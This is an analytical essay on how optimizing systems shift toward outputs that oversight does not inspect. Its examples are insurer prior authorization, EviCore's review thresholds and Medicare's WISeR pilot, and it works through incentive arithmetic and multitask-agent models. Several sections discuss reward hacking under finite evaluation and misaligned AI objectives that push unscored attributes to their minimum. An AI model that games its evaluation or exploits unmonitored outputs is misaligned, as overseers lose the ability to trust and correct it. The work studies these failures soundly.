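# How optimizing systems adapt when oversight inspects only one class of their outputs

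## How checking one kind of output changes the others

Overseers of organisations and computer systems that make decisions in bulk rarely have the staff to examine everything, so they examine the kind of decision that looks most likely to do harm. For example, a clinician reviews an insurer's refusals to pay for treatment but not its approvals. A tax office may be able to verify the revenue a firm declares but have little evidence for checking the costs it claims.

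One-sided review is oversight that inspects one class of a system's outputs (the reviewed class) and inspects the others (the unreviewed class) little or not at all. An optimizing system is a model, procedure or organisation in which training, tuning or incentives adjust behaviour to raise a score. Under one-sided review, such a system may move from a reviewed output to an unreviewed one that serves its objective almost as well, which is called substitution. Establishing substitution in a particular case requires evidence on three separate points: what incentive the review rule creates, what the system then did, and whether the rule was the cause.

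### One request, four endings

When an elderly patient enters a nursing facility after a fall, the doctor may ask the insurer to pay for thirty days of rehabilitation. The insurer's decision, before treatment, on whether it will pay is called prior authorization. The insurer can approve all thirty days, approve fewer (a partial approval), delay the decision, for instance by asking for more records, or deny the request. California law has the same four outcomes, allowing reviewers to "approve, modify, delay, or deny" a request on grounds of medical necessity, according to the California Assembly's analysis of Senate Bill 1120.

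*AI-Generated Denials* (Ziegler, 2026) recounts the case of Carol Clemens, a plaintiff in a class action against the insurer UnitedHealth Group. The complaint alleges that ten days after Clemens entered a skilled nursing facility in December 2023, the insurer refused to pay for a longer stay, although the doctor had prescribed one until at least January 18. Clemens appealed, lost within a day, and went home on January 3, then three days later fell again and suffered a severe brain bleed. The insurer's decision could be recorded as either a denial or a stay shorter than the doctor ordered, and the choice matters once a rule applies to only one of those labels.

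Suppose that a clinician must confirm every denial and that nobody checks the other three outcomes. Roughly similar rules exist. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), from the health-policy research organisation KFF, describes state laws under which only a licensed clinician may issue a denial, and a similar requirement for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that provide Medicare benefits. (The example simplifies the law, because statutes differ in what they count as a denial.) Such rules have a sensible rationale. A wrong denial deprives the patient of treatment, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money, which the insurer has every motive to notice without outside checks. That reasoning justifies leaving approvals unchecked, but not delays or partial approvals, which also withhold care.

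Axios' *Why prior authorization woes haven't disappeared* (2026) reported data from Silna, a software company that works for care providers. Large insurers denied fewer than 1 percent of requests but only partly approved roughly 15 percent of those for physical, occupational and speech therapy. The two percentages have different denominators and are reported without figures from earlier years. They show that insurers can withhold a good deal of care while denying very few requests, but not whether scrutiny of denials contributed to this.

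### The arithmetic of a single request

Give each output a saving S, which the system keeps if the output stands; a probability p that somebody inspects it; and a cost c that the system bears if the inspection finds an error. Inspectors miss things, so let d be the probability that they catch and reverse a wrongful output when they look at it. A reversal wipes out the saving. The expected gain from a wrongful output is then

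gain = S − p × d × (S + c).

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A wrongful denial saves the insurer 1,000 dollars if it stands. Clinicians inspect every denial (p = 1) and reverse 60 percent of the wrongful ones (d = 0.6), and a reversal carries no further cost (c = 0), so the expected gain from a wrongful denial is 400 dollars. Nobody inspects delays. Of the patients who face a delay, 45 percent give up, saving the insurer 1,000 dollars each. The rest eventually get their approval, which saves the insurer nothing, so the expected gain from a delay is 450 dollars. Prompt, full approval gains the insurer nothing, so delay is the most profitable of the three options.

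| Share of denials inspected | Gain from a wrongful denial | Gain from a delay | More profitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000 | $450 | Denial |
| 50% | $700 | $450 | Denial |
| About 92% | $450 | $450 | Tie |
| 100% | $400 | $450 | Delay |

The insurer's best choice changes when 1,000 − 600p equals 450, at an inspection rate of about 92 percent. Below that rate, the insurer keeps denying but makes less profit from it. Studies could therefore correctly find no substitution under a lax rule and a lot under a strict one.

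A penalty for each reversed denial lowers the inspection rate at which delay becomes more profitable than denial. If each reversal costs the insurer an extra 200 dollars, delay becomes the better choice once clinicians inspect 76 percent of denials. If the penalty exceeds about 667 dollars, a wrongful denial loses money on average under full inspection, while delay still gains 450 dollars. No penalty on denials can make approval the most profitable outcome while delay goes unpenalized. Partial approval can be more profitable than delay. Granting sixteen of the thirty days saves 467 dollars if savings are proportional to the days withheld, nobody inspects the decision and the patient accepts it.

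Patients also differ in how readily they give up. With full inspection and no penalty, delay works better than denial with patients whose chance of giving up exceeds 40 percent, and denial remains better with the rest. Replacing denials with delays should therefore most affect people who cannot wait or do not know how to press their case. Researchers can test this prediction, and confirming it would be better evidence of substitution than a rise in average waiting time, which a surge in requests would also produce.

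Without review, a hundred patients whom the insurer wrongly refuses all go without care. If the insurer keeps denying under full review, forty go without. If it switches to delay, forty-five go without and the other fifty-five wait for care, while the number of denials drops from a hundred to zero. In this example, the rule does a lot of good, though less than the denial count suggests and a little less than the reversal rate would have led anyone to forecast.

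### Tuning, learning and survival

The arithmetic shows which direction of change is profitable, but not how a system comes to move that way. This can happen in at least three ways, and only deliberate tuning requires anyone to intend the result.

In deliberate tuning, someone sees which outputs are rewarded and changes a setting. *Not Medically Necessary* (ProPublica and the Capitol Forum, 2024) describes such a setting at EviCore, a Cigna-owned company that reviews treatment requests for health plans covering about 100 million people. EviCore's algorithm can approve a request but cannot deny one. It estimates each request's chance of approval and sends those below a threshold to nurses and doctors, and only a doctor can issue a final denial. Five former employees said the company could move the threshold. More requests are denied when everything scoring below 95 percent goes to human review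 than when the cut-off is 75 percent. Cigna replied that EviCore uses algorithms only to speed up approvals and that the teams who build them work apart from the reviewers.

If the former employees are right, this tuning led to more denials, so it is not a case of substitution. It is relevant because a doctor signed off on every denial, but no one inspected the earlier, adjustable decision about which requests the doctor would see. Dave Jones, a former insurance commissioner of California, told the reporters that raising or lowering the number of manual reviews did not appear to violate any standard.

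A system trained on one-sided feedback can shift towards unchecked outputs without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a program recommends an outcome for each patient's request, and its developers retrain it every month on the record of past errors. The record includes denials that were reversed but not requests that patients abandoned, because giving up doesn't lead to a finding of error. Each round of training lowers the estimated value of a denial and leaves the estimated value of a delay unchanged, so the program gradually recommends more delays.

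Computer scientists study a simplified version of this problem called apple tasting. A learner meets apples one at a time and either tastes or discards each. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one both count as mistakes, but the learner finds out the truth only about the apples it tastes. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, calculate how many more mistakes this missing feedback causes. Suppose exactly one kind of apple, out of infinitely many, is good. A learner that gets the truth after every guess can call each apple rotten until it is wrong once, which reveals the good kind. Under apple-tasting feedback, the same strategy discards the good kind every time and never uncovers the error. The learner therefore has to taste now and then, which risks further mistakes, and even the best strategy's expected number of mistakes grows with the square root of the number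 of apples. If instead exactly one kind is rotten, which is an equally simple case, the learner can taste everything until it finds the rotten kind and makes only one mistake, because tasting reveals the error.

Letting the learner pick its own cases does not remove the gap in the record. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner chooses which apple to judge next but still records a blank after every discard. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" for data in which the true outcome is known only for cases that received one of the possible decisions, as in bail and lending. The insurance program is in one respect worse off than the apple taster. The apple taster's unseen mistakes count against it, so exploring can improve its score. The insurance program's score counts only reversed denials, so it is unaffected when a patient doesn't appeal, and exploration has no value.

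Survival can change a population of systems even if no individual system changes. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, proposed that economists treat the market as an "adoptive mechanism" that selects among firms, so that they would not have to assume that firms maximize profit or foresee much. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, applied similar reasoning to research. In their simulation, as *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (2023) describes it, selection acts on laboratories, and rewards for publishing more lower the quality of research and raise the rate of false discoveries whatever the researchers intend. According to *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, the process needs both a bottleneck in hiring and promotion and an exploitable metric that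 helps people get through it.

Insurers often hire outside companies to review requests, and according to KFF, the federal government does the same in WISeR, a pilot of AI-assisted prior authorization in traditional Medicare. A company that reviews for insurers can lose its contract at each renewal. ProPublica reported that EviCore has to demonstrate savings or its clients have little reason to stay. In a hypothetical market, half the business starts with vendors that habitually deny requests and half with vendors that habitually ask for more paperwork, with respective gains of 400 and 450 dollars, as in the example above. If clients shift business at each renewal in proportion to savings, the paperwork vendors hold about 76 percent of the market after ten renewals, even though no vendor has changed its procedure.

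What an investigator can find depends on which of these processes is at work. Tuning leaves threshold settings and memos. One-sided learning leaves a training record in which one class of output has no errors. Survival leaves nothing incriminating inside any single firm, because it can happen without anyone responding to the rule.

### Agents with several tasks

Economists studied a general version of this problem well before it arose for machines. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) model an agent who divides effort among several tasks for a principal, such as an employer. The efforts t₁, t₂ and so on bring the principal a benefit B and cost the agent C, which rises ever more steeply with effort. The principal sees only noisy signals of effort and pays a wage that rises linearly with those signals. The agent dislikes risk and the principal is indifferent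 to it.

Their main illustration is a teacher who teaches both basic skills, which a test can measure, and higher-order thinking, which it cannot. How strongly should pay depend on the test? If the teacher does some of both, the best rate of reward α₁ for test results is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are how much the principal values a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking, respectively. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how fast the marginal cost of each task rises with effort, r is the agent's aversion to risk, and σ² is the noise in the test. The argument depends on C₁₂, which measures how effort on one task changes the marginal cost of the other. If effort on basic skills raises the marginal cost of teaching thinking, the tasks are substitutes, C₁₂ is positive, and the best reward shrinks. If it lowers that cost, the tasks are complements and the best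 reward grows. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) uses the same definitions.

Suppose the test is free of noise, C₁₂/C₂₂ is one half, and extra effort on either task is worth 1. The best rate is then 0.5, half of what it would be if the tasks did not interact. If extra effort on teaching children to think is worth 3 instead, the best rate is −0.5, so the school should pay teachers to drill less.

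Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove an extreme case, using a building contractor instead of the teacher. A homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time, but not the care and attention to detail that go into the work. They assume that the contractor can move attention freely between tasks, will put in some effort even for a fixed wage, and produces nothing of value if the unmeasured task gets no attention. Under these assumptions, the best contract contains no incentives, because even the smallest bonus for punctuality would draw all of the contractor's attention to finishing on time.

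This adds a mechanism to one-sided review that the four-outcome arithmetic lacks. Confirming denials carefully takes clinicians' time, and that time may come from the people who would otherwise clear pending requests. Delays can then grow even though nobody profits from them. The contractor result also qualifies the fairly optimistic count of a hundred patients. In that count, checking denials left patients better off than not checking, whereas in the contractor result, an incentive on one task leaves the principal worse off than no incentive because it takes effort away from a task the agent was already doing unprompted.

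Studies of the electronics industry by Anderson and by Anderson and Schmittlein are consistent with the theory. Firms tended to employ their own sales staff, rather than independent agents on commission, when they found it hard to measure what each salesperson sold. This difficulty predicted the choice better than any other factor studied. However, the evidence comes from comparisons between settings rather than an experiment in which one firm changed what it measured.

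Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to trained AI systems. Quality has N dimensions, and the evaluation covers only K of them. A parameter λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation drives behaviour, relative to the designer's own objective. A dimension that the designer values at w gets an effective weight of λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation rewards it at rate r, and only (1 − λ)w if the evaluation leaves it out. The unevaluated dimensions therefore have the lowest weight relative to their value to the designer, and a system with a fixed budget of effort puts too little into them.

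Wang and Huang call this outcome inevitable. Their axioms do guarantee the direction of the effect, but the effect can be small. For example, suppose two dimensions are equally valuable, one of them is evaluated at its true value, λ is one half, and quality equals the square root of effort. The system puts 80 percent of its effort into the evaluated dimension instead of the optimal 50 percent, yet total quality falls by only about 5 percent. The loss would be greater with larger values of λ or dimensions that matter more.

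### A score that leaves something out

The agent in these models neglects what nobody measures, but only up to a point, because it still cares somewhat about those things or has limited effort. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) removes both limits. A state of the world has L attributes, and a person's utility U rises with each. A constraint limits which states are feasible. Increasing any attribute uses up room under the constraint, so at the limit, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. A machine maximizes a score that increases with some of the attributes and omits the others.

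Their first theorem shows that if the process settles at some state, every attribute omitted from the score is at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed room to raise an attribute in the score. The score would then rise, so the process would not yet have settled.

An attribute at its floor need not be disastrous, and in the paper's words the end state "may not even be suboptimal". The second theorem gives the condition under which it must be bad. For any level of utility, however low, optimizing an incomplete score will push utility to that level or lower, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete score exactly when the feasible states above any given utility form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, this means that a large enough change in any direction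 makes the world either impossible or undesirable. This is usually due to diminishing returns, since the hundredth unit of a scored attribute adds little utility, while the omitted attribute has become scarce and valuable.

One example is a recommendation service whose total utility depends on advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of its community. The designers score the system only on revenue and engagement. As the system optimizes that score, total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. It eventually falls whichever two attributes the designers choose.

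If the insurer's score counts money saved and denials reversed but omits speed, then under the theorem, decisions become as slow as other constraints allow. A binding seven-day deadline would keep the delay short, but if the clock stops whenever the insurer asks for another document, the delay can grow much longer. The theorem's assumptions are severe, though. The system must be able to trade any attribute against any other, must give no weight to the omitted ones, and must optimize as far as possible. Most insurers employ doctors who object and have customers who can leave, so the partial neglect in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model probably describes them better.

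Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a person can avoid losing value to an incomplete score in two ways. If the machine has to hold the omitted attributes constant, and the score weights the rest as the person does, every gain in the score is a real gain. Alternatively, the person can revise the score at regular intervals, before the world has changed much, so that it always includes the attributes that matter most at the margin. This second guarantee requires a machine that sacrifices an omitted attribute only when that frees resources for a scored one. If the machine may destroy value for a negligible gain, the person gets the best guarantee by switching it off immediately.

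Inspecting every class of output would not eliminate the problem either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) builds on the same framework but gives the trained agent an objective that includes every attribute people care about, and still finds conditions under which pursuing that objective leads to catastrophe. How overseers weigh an attribute matters, as well as whether they inspect it.

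### When no shift should follow

Substitution needs an unreviewed output that does nearly the same job. If only 20 percent of patients give up when they meet a delay, delay gains the insurer 200 dollars, against 400 for a denial under full review. The insurer therefore keeps denying, and clinicians reverse 60 percent of the wrongful denials, as intended. How close the substitute must be depends on the penalty. If fines make wrongful denials unprofitable, a delay worth 200 dollars becomes the insurer's most profitable option. The distortion weakens or even reverses when good work on reviewed outputs also improves unreviewed ones. For example, a clinician who has to read the file properly before confirming a denial may find grounds to approve a request that would otherwise have sat in a queue.

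Checking one kind of output changes the others only if there is also something to gain and a process that responds to that gain. Wang and Huang's result does not hold if behaviour does not react to the evaluation, which is nearly the case for a fixed rulebook that nobody retunes. The gain also depends on how a company is paid. According to ProPublica, some of EviCore's contracts pay a flat rate, while others let the company keep part or all of what it saves. A flat rate removes the direct reward for withholding care, but not the pressure to show savings when the contract comes up for renewal.

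Finally, the system may shift without doing harm. If review makes wrongful denials expensive and the insurer responds by promptly approving needed care in full, the unreviewed class has grown and the rule has worked. But it can be very hard to establish whether an unreviewed class is harmless. After EviCore began screening doctors' requests for scans for Vermont's Medicaid programme, cardiology requests fell by 38 percent in just over a year, and radiology requests fell by 16 percent over the period the company presented. At a Kansas hearing, an EviCore executive attributed such declines to doctors making fewer inappropriate requests when they know they are being watched. Doctors say the effort of fighting the company also deters them from making legitimate requests. Either explanation would account for the fall, and nobody can inspect the requests that doctors never made, because they leave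 no file.

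## Medicare's WISeR pilot: clinicians check denials, and denials earn the fee

The insurer in the earlier example keeps whatever it saves when a patient goes without care, so it can profit from a denial, a delay or a partial approval. In Medicare's WISeR pilot, private companies review doctors' requests, but the government keeps most of the savings and pays the companies only for denials. A clinician must confirm each denial before it goes out. Because the companies' reward and the main check on their work both apply to denials, they have less reason than the insurer to shift to delays or partial approvals.

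WISeR is short for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began the pilot on January 1, 2026, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and plans to run it through 2031. In traditional Medicare, the pilot covers thirteen services that CMS considers prone to waste and fraud, including steroid injections in the spine, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. According to KFF Health News' *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, a federal inspector general warned that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes had risen by nearly 700 percent in two years.

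According to CMS, one technology company reviews requests in each state: Cohere Health in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona. The companies use AI to compare patients' records with Medicare's coverage criteria. Humata's software, like EviCore's, can approve a request but cannot refuse one, according to HIT Consultant (2025). Humata's chief executive told KFF Health News that 88 percent of cases in which the clinical data support approval get an "immediate yes."

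### The possible answers to a request

A doctor can ask for approval before treating a patient, or treat first and let the company review the bill before Medicare pays it. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) describes several possible answers to a request made in advance.

An affirmation, or approval, means the company has found that the treatment meets Medicare's criteria. It is valid for 120 days. The guide doesn't require a clinician to confirm it, so software can approve a request on its own. The company earns nothing for an affirmation.

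The pilot calls a denial a "non-affirmation," and a company can earn a fee for issuing one. Before a denial, a clinician must review the request and confirm that it does not meet the criteria. CMS notes in its fact sheet for doctors that these clinicians work for the companies. A company may also deny a request because it contains technical errors or lacks documentation.

Since April 6, 2026, companies have also been able to issue a partial affirmation, which approves some of the procedure codes in a request and refuses others. Each refused code needs the same clinician review as a full denial and can earn a fee in the same way.

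A dismissal closes a request without anyone judging medical need. No clinician has to review it, and it earns no fee. If a request is dismissed because the treatment falls outside the pilot, the doctor can provide the treatment and bill as usual. If the patient's Medicare number is missing or wrong, the doctor has to submit a new request. In the pilot's first week, Innovaccer warned Ohio doctors through CGS Medicare's *WISeR Tips & Tricks* (2026) that adding procedure codes from the wrong list could also trigger a dismissal.

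Companies may also dismiss duplicates. A duplicate is a doctor's repeat request for the same treatment for the same patient, made before the company has answered the earlier one. If the company is late to answer and the doctor asks again, it can therefore dismiss the repeat request.

CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient's life, health or recovery. A delay doesn't need a clinician's approval and earns no fee. But it counts against the company's quality score, which affects the fees the company earns on denials.

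In pre-payment review, the route for doctors who treat first, a clinician reviews every claim, including those the company approves, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. The company asks for the medical records, the doctor has 45 days to send them, and the company must decide within three days of receiving everything it needs. If no records arrive, Medicare denies the claim. Because the patient has already had the treatment, the doctor or hospital bears the immediate cost of a delay.

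| Output | Must a clinician review it? | Does anyone judge medical need? | Can it earn a fee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmation | No | Yes, possibly software alone | No |
| Non-affirmation | Yes | Yes, though the ground may be technical | Yes |
| Partial affirmation | Only the refused codes | Yes | Yes, for the refused codes |
| Dismissal | No | No | No |
| Late answer | No | Not until the company decides | No, and it can reduce other fees |
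| Pre-payment approval | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pre-payment denial | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Clinicians inspect only denials in review before treatment, but they inspect both approvals and denials in review before payment. On both routes, only a denial can earn money.

### What a denial earns

CMS bases the fee on a regional benchmark, which is roughly what Medicare paid, on average over the previous year, for a visit that included the treatment. It leaves out the patient's share of the bill. CMS then applies the WISeR discount, the percentage of claims for that treatment in the state that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. The discount prevents companies from collecting fees for savings that Medicare was already making. The company receives 25 percent of what remains, adjusted for quality:

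fee = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier.

The quality multiplier is 100 percent for a company that earns at least 85 percent of the available quality points, 95 percent for one that earns between 60 and 84 percent, and 90 percent for one that earns less.

Suppose the benchmark is 2,000 dollars and a 10 percent discount reduces it to 1,800 dollars. A company with a good quality score gets a quarter of that, or 450 dollars, for a denial. The same denial earns 427.50 dollars in the middle quality band and 405 dollars in the lowest. A company in the lowest band could make up the lost income by issuing about 11 percent more denials that qualify for payment.

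The fee also rises with the price of the treatment. With the same discount, denying a treatment with a 10,000-dollar benchmark earns 2,250 dollars, although reviewing it may take no more work. In pre-payment review, CMS applies the same percentages to the amount Medicare would have paid on that claim.

Medicare's regional contractors, which process ordinary claims, have no such stake in the result. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that CMS pays them for pre-payment reviews based on what the reviews cost. Under WISeR, the companies' pay depends on the spending they avert.

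### What limits the incentive to deny

CMS included safeguards against wrongful denials. A doctor can resubmit a denied request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician who specializes in the condition. If the doctor resubmits within 120 days and the company approves the request, the company gets no fee for the original denial. It must also process resubmissions at its own expense and normally cannot collect a second fee for denying one. CMS argues that this gives companies a reason to decide correctly the first time.

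The strength of that reason depends on how often doctors resubmit wrongly denied requests. Suppose a denial that stands earns the company $450 and, for illustration, that each resubmission costs the company $100 to process and always succeeds. If doctors resubmit 60 percent of wrongly denied requests, the company earns an average of 0.4 × 450 − 0.6 × 100 = $120 per wrongful denial, compared with nothing for a prompt approval. Wrongful denials are profitable unless doctors resubmit more than about 82 percent of these requests. This calculation leaves out the cost of the clinician's first review and any penalty from CMS, both of which make denial less attractive.

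CMS treats a request made after the 120-day limit as a new one, so its approval no longer cancels the fee for the original denial. Under the guide's wording, denying the later request could earn another fee, although CMS describes the design as one payment per patient for a given service.

Appeals are a second safeguard. If an appeal succeeds after CMS has paid the company's fee, CMS takes it back. But a doctor cannot appeal a non-affirmation directly. The doctor must first provide the treatment, submit a claim and wait for Medicare to deny it. The safeguard therefore works only when someone is willing to provide the treatment without knowing whether Medicare will pay. If the patient goes without the treatment, there is no claim to appeal, and the company keeps its fee.

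One patient's case shows how these safeguards can cancel a fee without preventing harm. Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old in Washington state, needed a steroid injection for severe back pain. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from the Office of Senator Maria Cantwell, reports that he received a denial on March 4, 2026, and an approval on March 30, more than seven weeks after the initial application. He could not drive or leave the house while he waited. Under the payment rules, the reversal should have cost Virtix its fee.

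The clinician's review comes before all these corrections, and it is hard to judge how many errors it catches. The clinician works for a company that profits from denials, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, points to research showing that AI recommendations often influence human decisions. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, told KFF Health News that the reviewer refused a spinal procedure because the patient had numbness, although Webb had documented four times that there was none. Doctors suspect that AI causes such mistakes. Humata's chief executive said he had not heard of any AI hallucinations. A tired reviewer could also make the same error.

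CMS can also check outputs that clinicians never see. It says it will regularly audit whether the companies' decisions follow Medicare's criteria, and it measures how quickly they answer. If a company performs poorly, CMS can demand a corrective-action plan, withhold payment or remove it from the pilot. These powers matter more than the quality multiplier, since losing the contract would cost a company far more than 10 percent of its fees. Their effect depends on how likely CMS is to use them.

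An exemption scheme limits reviews of doctors whose requests usually succeed. A provider qualifies by submitting at least ten requests in an assessment period and having at least 90 percent approved. The companies may lower the threshold but not raise it. The first exemptions were due to start in July 2026 and last at least a year. During that time, the company may ask for records in no more than ten cases a year to check care that would otherwise go unreviewed, and Medicare can take back payment for treatment that the records do not justify.

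Exemptions also affect the companies' income, because a company cannot earn a prior-authorization fee by denying an exempt provider's request. A provider with eighteen approvals out of twenty qualifies for an exemption, but one more denial would lower the rate to 85 percent and keep the provider under review. That gives a company some reason to issue the extra denial. But reviewing a provider with a 90 percent approval rate may not be profitable. At 450 dollars per denial, the company earns an average of 45 dollars per request, so if each review costs more than that, it would do better to exempt the provider.

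### Late answers, missing letters and 20,000 denials

Most of what the public knows about the companies' early performance comes from a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit that EFF filed in March 2026. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) described about 1,000 pages of contracts, status reports and complaints. In October, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced the release of more than 800 additional pages.

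According to EFF, the companies failed to answer a significant number of requests within 72 hours during the first few months, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. Two companies together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix denied more requests than it approved. These are counts of decisions rather than fees, so they include denials the companies later reversed. They also don't measure how many denials were wrong, since doctors new to the process may have sent incomplete records.

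Hanson examined letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. On February 6, CMS told Genzeon that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. Three weeks later, CMS wrote to Zyter after learning that the company had sent no decision letters. In March, it questioned Virtix about blank or incomplete letters and about "denial patterns that raise questions" over whether the company was following the pilot's guidance.

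Virtix later had to submit a corrective-action plan. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) stressed that CMS's findings concerned the company's operational performance, including missed deadlines, and not the accuracy of its AI tools. CMS was therefore watching an output other than denials, though this case does not show how quickly it would act on a less obvious delay.

About a month before the pilot launched, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was incomplete and that it had not had time to test it fully with doctors. It planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready, explaining that "auto-affirming is the only path available" because CMS would not postpone the start. Approvals earn no fee, so the plan meant giving up income. But they also need no clinician, so Innovaccer could issue them cheaply without working software.

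This plan is the closest thing in the records to a deliberate move into an unreviewed class of outputs. It would have put Medicare's money at risk rather than patients' access to care, and the company attributed it to the deadline. Doctors in Ohio still complained of long waits in survey responses from March 2026, and one reported waiting more than a month and a half for the tracking number doctors need to bill. Innovaccer's online portal, due on January 5, was still not working a month later, and on February 20 CMS demanded a corrective-action plan and threatened to withhold payment.

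Later figures from Ohio suggest that dismissals are common. *CMS WISeR Model*, a slide presentation by Innovaccer and the Ohio State Medical Association, reports 45,000 cases since May 2026. About 22 percent were dismissed, about 15 percent were waiting for medical records, and Innovaccer was affirming about 80 percent. The last figure cannot be a share of all cases, because the three shares add up to more than 100 percent. If it is a share of the cases that were neither dismissed nor waiting, there were about 9,900 dismissals and only about 5,700 denials.

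That makes dismissal an important output to watch, but it doesn't mean that 9,900 patients lost care. The presentation lists services outside the pilot and ineligible providers among the reasons for dismissal. In such cases, the doctor can often treat the patient without approval. A breakdown by reason would separate these cases from those where a clerical error made the doctor start over.

Hospitals in Washington state have provided the most detailed public account of delays to patients. The state's hospital association surveyed 16 hospitals in April 2026 and found that procedures once completed in about two weeks were taking four to eight. At the University of Washington's medical system, answers to both urgent and routine requests took an average of 15 to 20 days, and almost 100 patients were waiting for steroid injections.

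The survey is small and covers only one company's state, and its results reached the public through the office of a senator who opposes the pilot. The hospitals also had good reason to complain about the programme, which had forced them to hire staff. One of the university's comparisons is particularly doubtful, because its approval times before WISeR may be targets rather than measurements. They are one day for urgent requests and three days for routine ones, exactly the limits that CMS set for the pilot, according to the report. Even so, the waits of 15 to 20 days far exceed those limits and agree with CMS's findings that the companies were answering late.

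### Whether the incentives caused the delays

The pilot's payment rules reward companies for denying care but not for delaying it. A company gets paid for a denial but gets nothing for a request it dismisses or leaves unanswered, and delay may lower its quality score. If a patient gives up before the company decides, Medicare keeps the entire saving. The rules therefore support only half of what the Office of Senator Maria Cantwell (2026) said in a letter to the health secretary, that the pilot "financially rewards contractors for delaying or denying care".

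Delay could still help a company indirectly, by letting it employ fewer reviewers. If a company had 1,000 denials that each earned 450 dollars, falling into the lowest quality band would cost it 45,000 dollars, which could be less than the cost of enough staff to answer on time. This incentive to save on labour would exist even if no clinician checked denials. A company that expects CMS to withhold payment or end its contract would see much less advantage in understaffing.

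Medicare has a more direct interest in delay. Miranda Yaver, a health-policy researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, told KFF Health News that prior authorization saves insurers money partly by imposing waits and inconvenience on patients. If CMS judged WISeR mainly by how far spending fell, it would count treatment that patients abandoned as a success. The companies would also benefit if CMS expanded the pilot as a result, but this incentive is much weaker than a fee for each denial.

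The companies probably did not learn from their fees to delay requests, because the late answers of January and February came before CMS had paid any fees for those decisions. CMS waits at least 120 days after each quarter ends before calculating what it owes, so it could not settle the fees for January to March until late July. It may pay part of the money in advance, but only after the quarter ends. A company could still have planned around the published formula.

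The companies have a simpler explanation. CMS announced the pilot in June 2025 and launched it about six months later. Genzeon took "full responsibility" for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter said it had joined about a month after the others and that its problems were technical and did not affect clinical review. These explanations are self-serving, but Innovaccer's warning is harder to dismiss as an excuse because it came before the problems began.

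Some of the waiting may have come from administrative problems rather than clinical decisions, and these problems earned the companies no fee. Genzeon's 459 cases were waiting for letters, and Zyter also had a problem with letters. Doctors also need a tracking number from Medicare's own claims system, which can take 24 to 36 hours to generate. In Washington, Virtix let only the employee who had submitted a request see its progress, so colleagues could not follow up when that person was away.

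Reviewing only denials could still have lengthened queues by drawing clinicians away from pending requests, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict. Staffing records could show whether queues grew when clinicians spent more hours on denials.

The number of denials also fits poorly with a shift from denial to delay, which should reduce denials. Virtix was late but was still denying more requests than it approved. The fee could explain the many denials, and poor organization could explain the lateness. However, the same pattern would appear if many doctors had sent incomplete records to an understaffed company, so it does not show that the fee caused the denials.

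There is better evidence on whether the pilot as a whole reduced care. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarizes a JAMA study by Neprash and Barnett, who used electronic health records to compare the six pilot states with the rest of the country during the first half of 2026. Spinal steroid injections fell by 7 percent in the pilot states and rose by 14 percent elsewhere. Use of the pilot's other services fell by 22 percent in the pilot states and by 4 percent elsewhere.

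Neprash and Barnett also looked at services that CMS had planned to include but never did. Use of these fell by 2 percent in the pilot states and rose by 5 percent elsewhere, a difference that was not statistically significant. This makes it more likely that prior authorization caused the larger falls, rather than something else in those states. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, CMS chose the states partly because it could compare them with others, although it also considered the volume of services.

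The comparison cannot separate the effects of denials, late answers, dismissals and doctors' decisions not to request approval. The effect was smaller in the second quarter than in the first, which could have happened because backlogs that had delayed treatment cleared or because doctors learned which documents to send. Neprash and Barnett also could not tell whether the care that patients missed was wasteful. Their data included patients outside Medicare, which would tend to make the effect on Medicare patients look smaller than it was.

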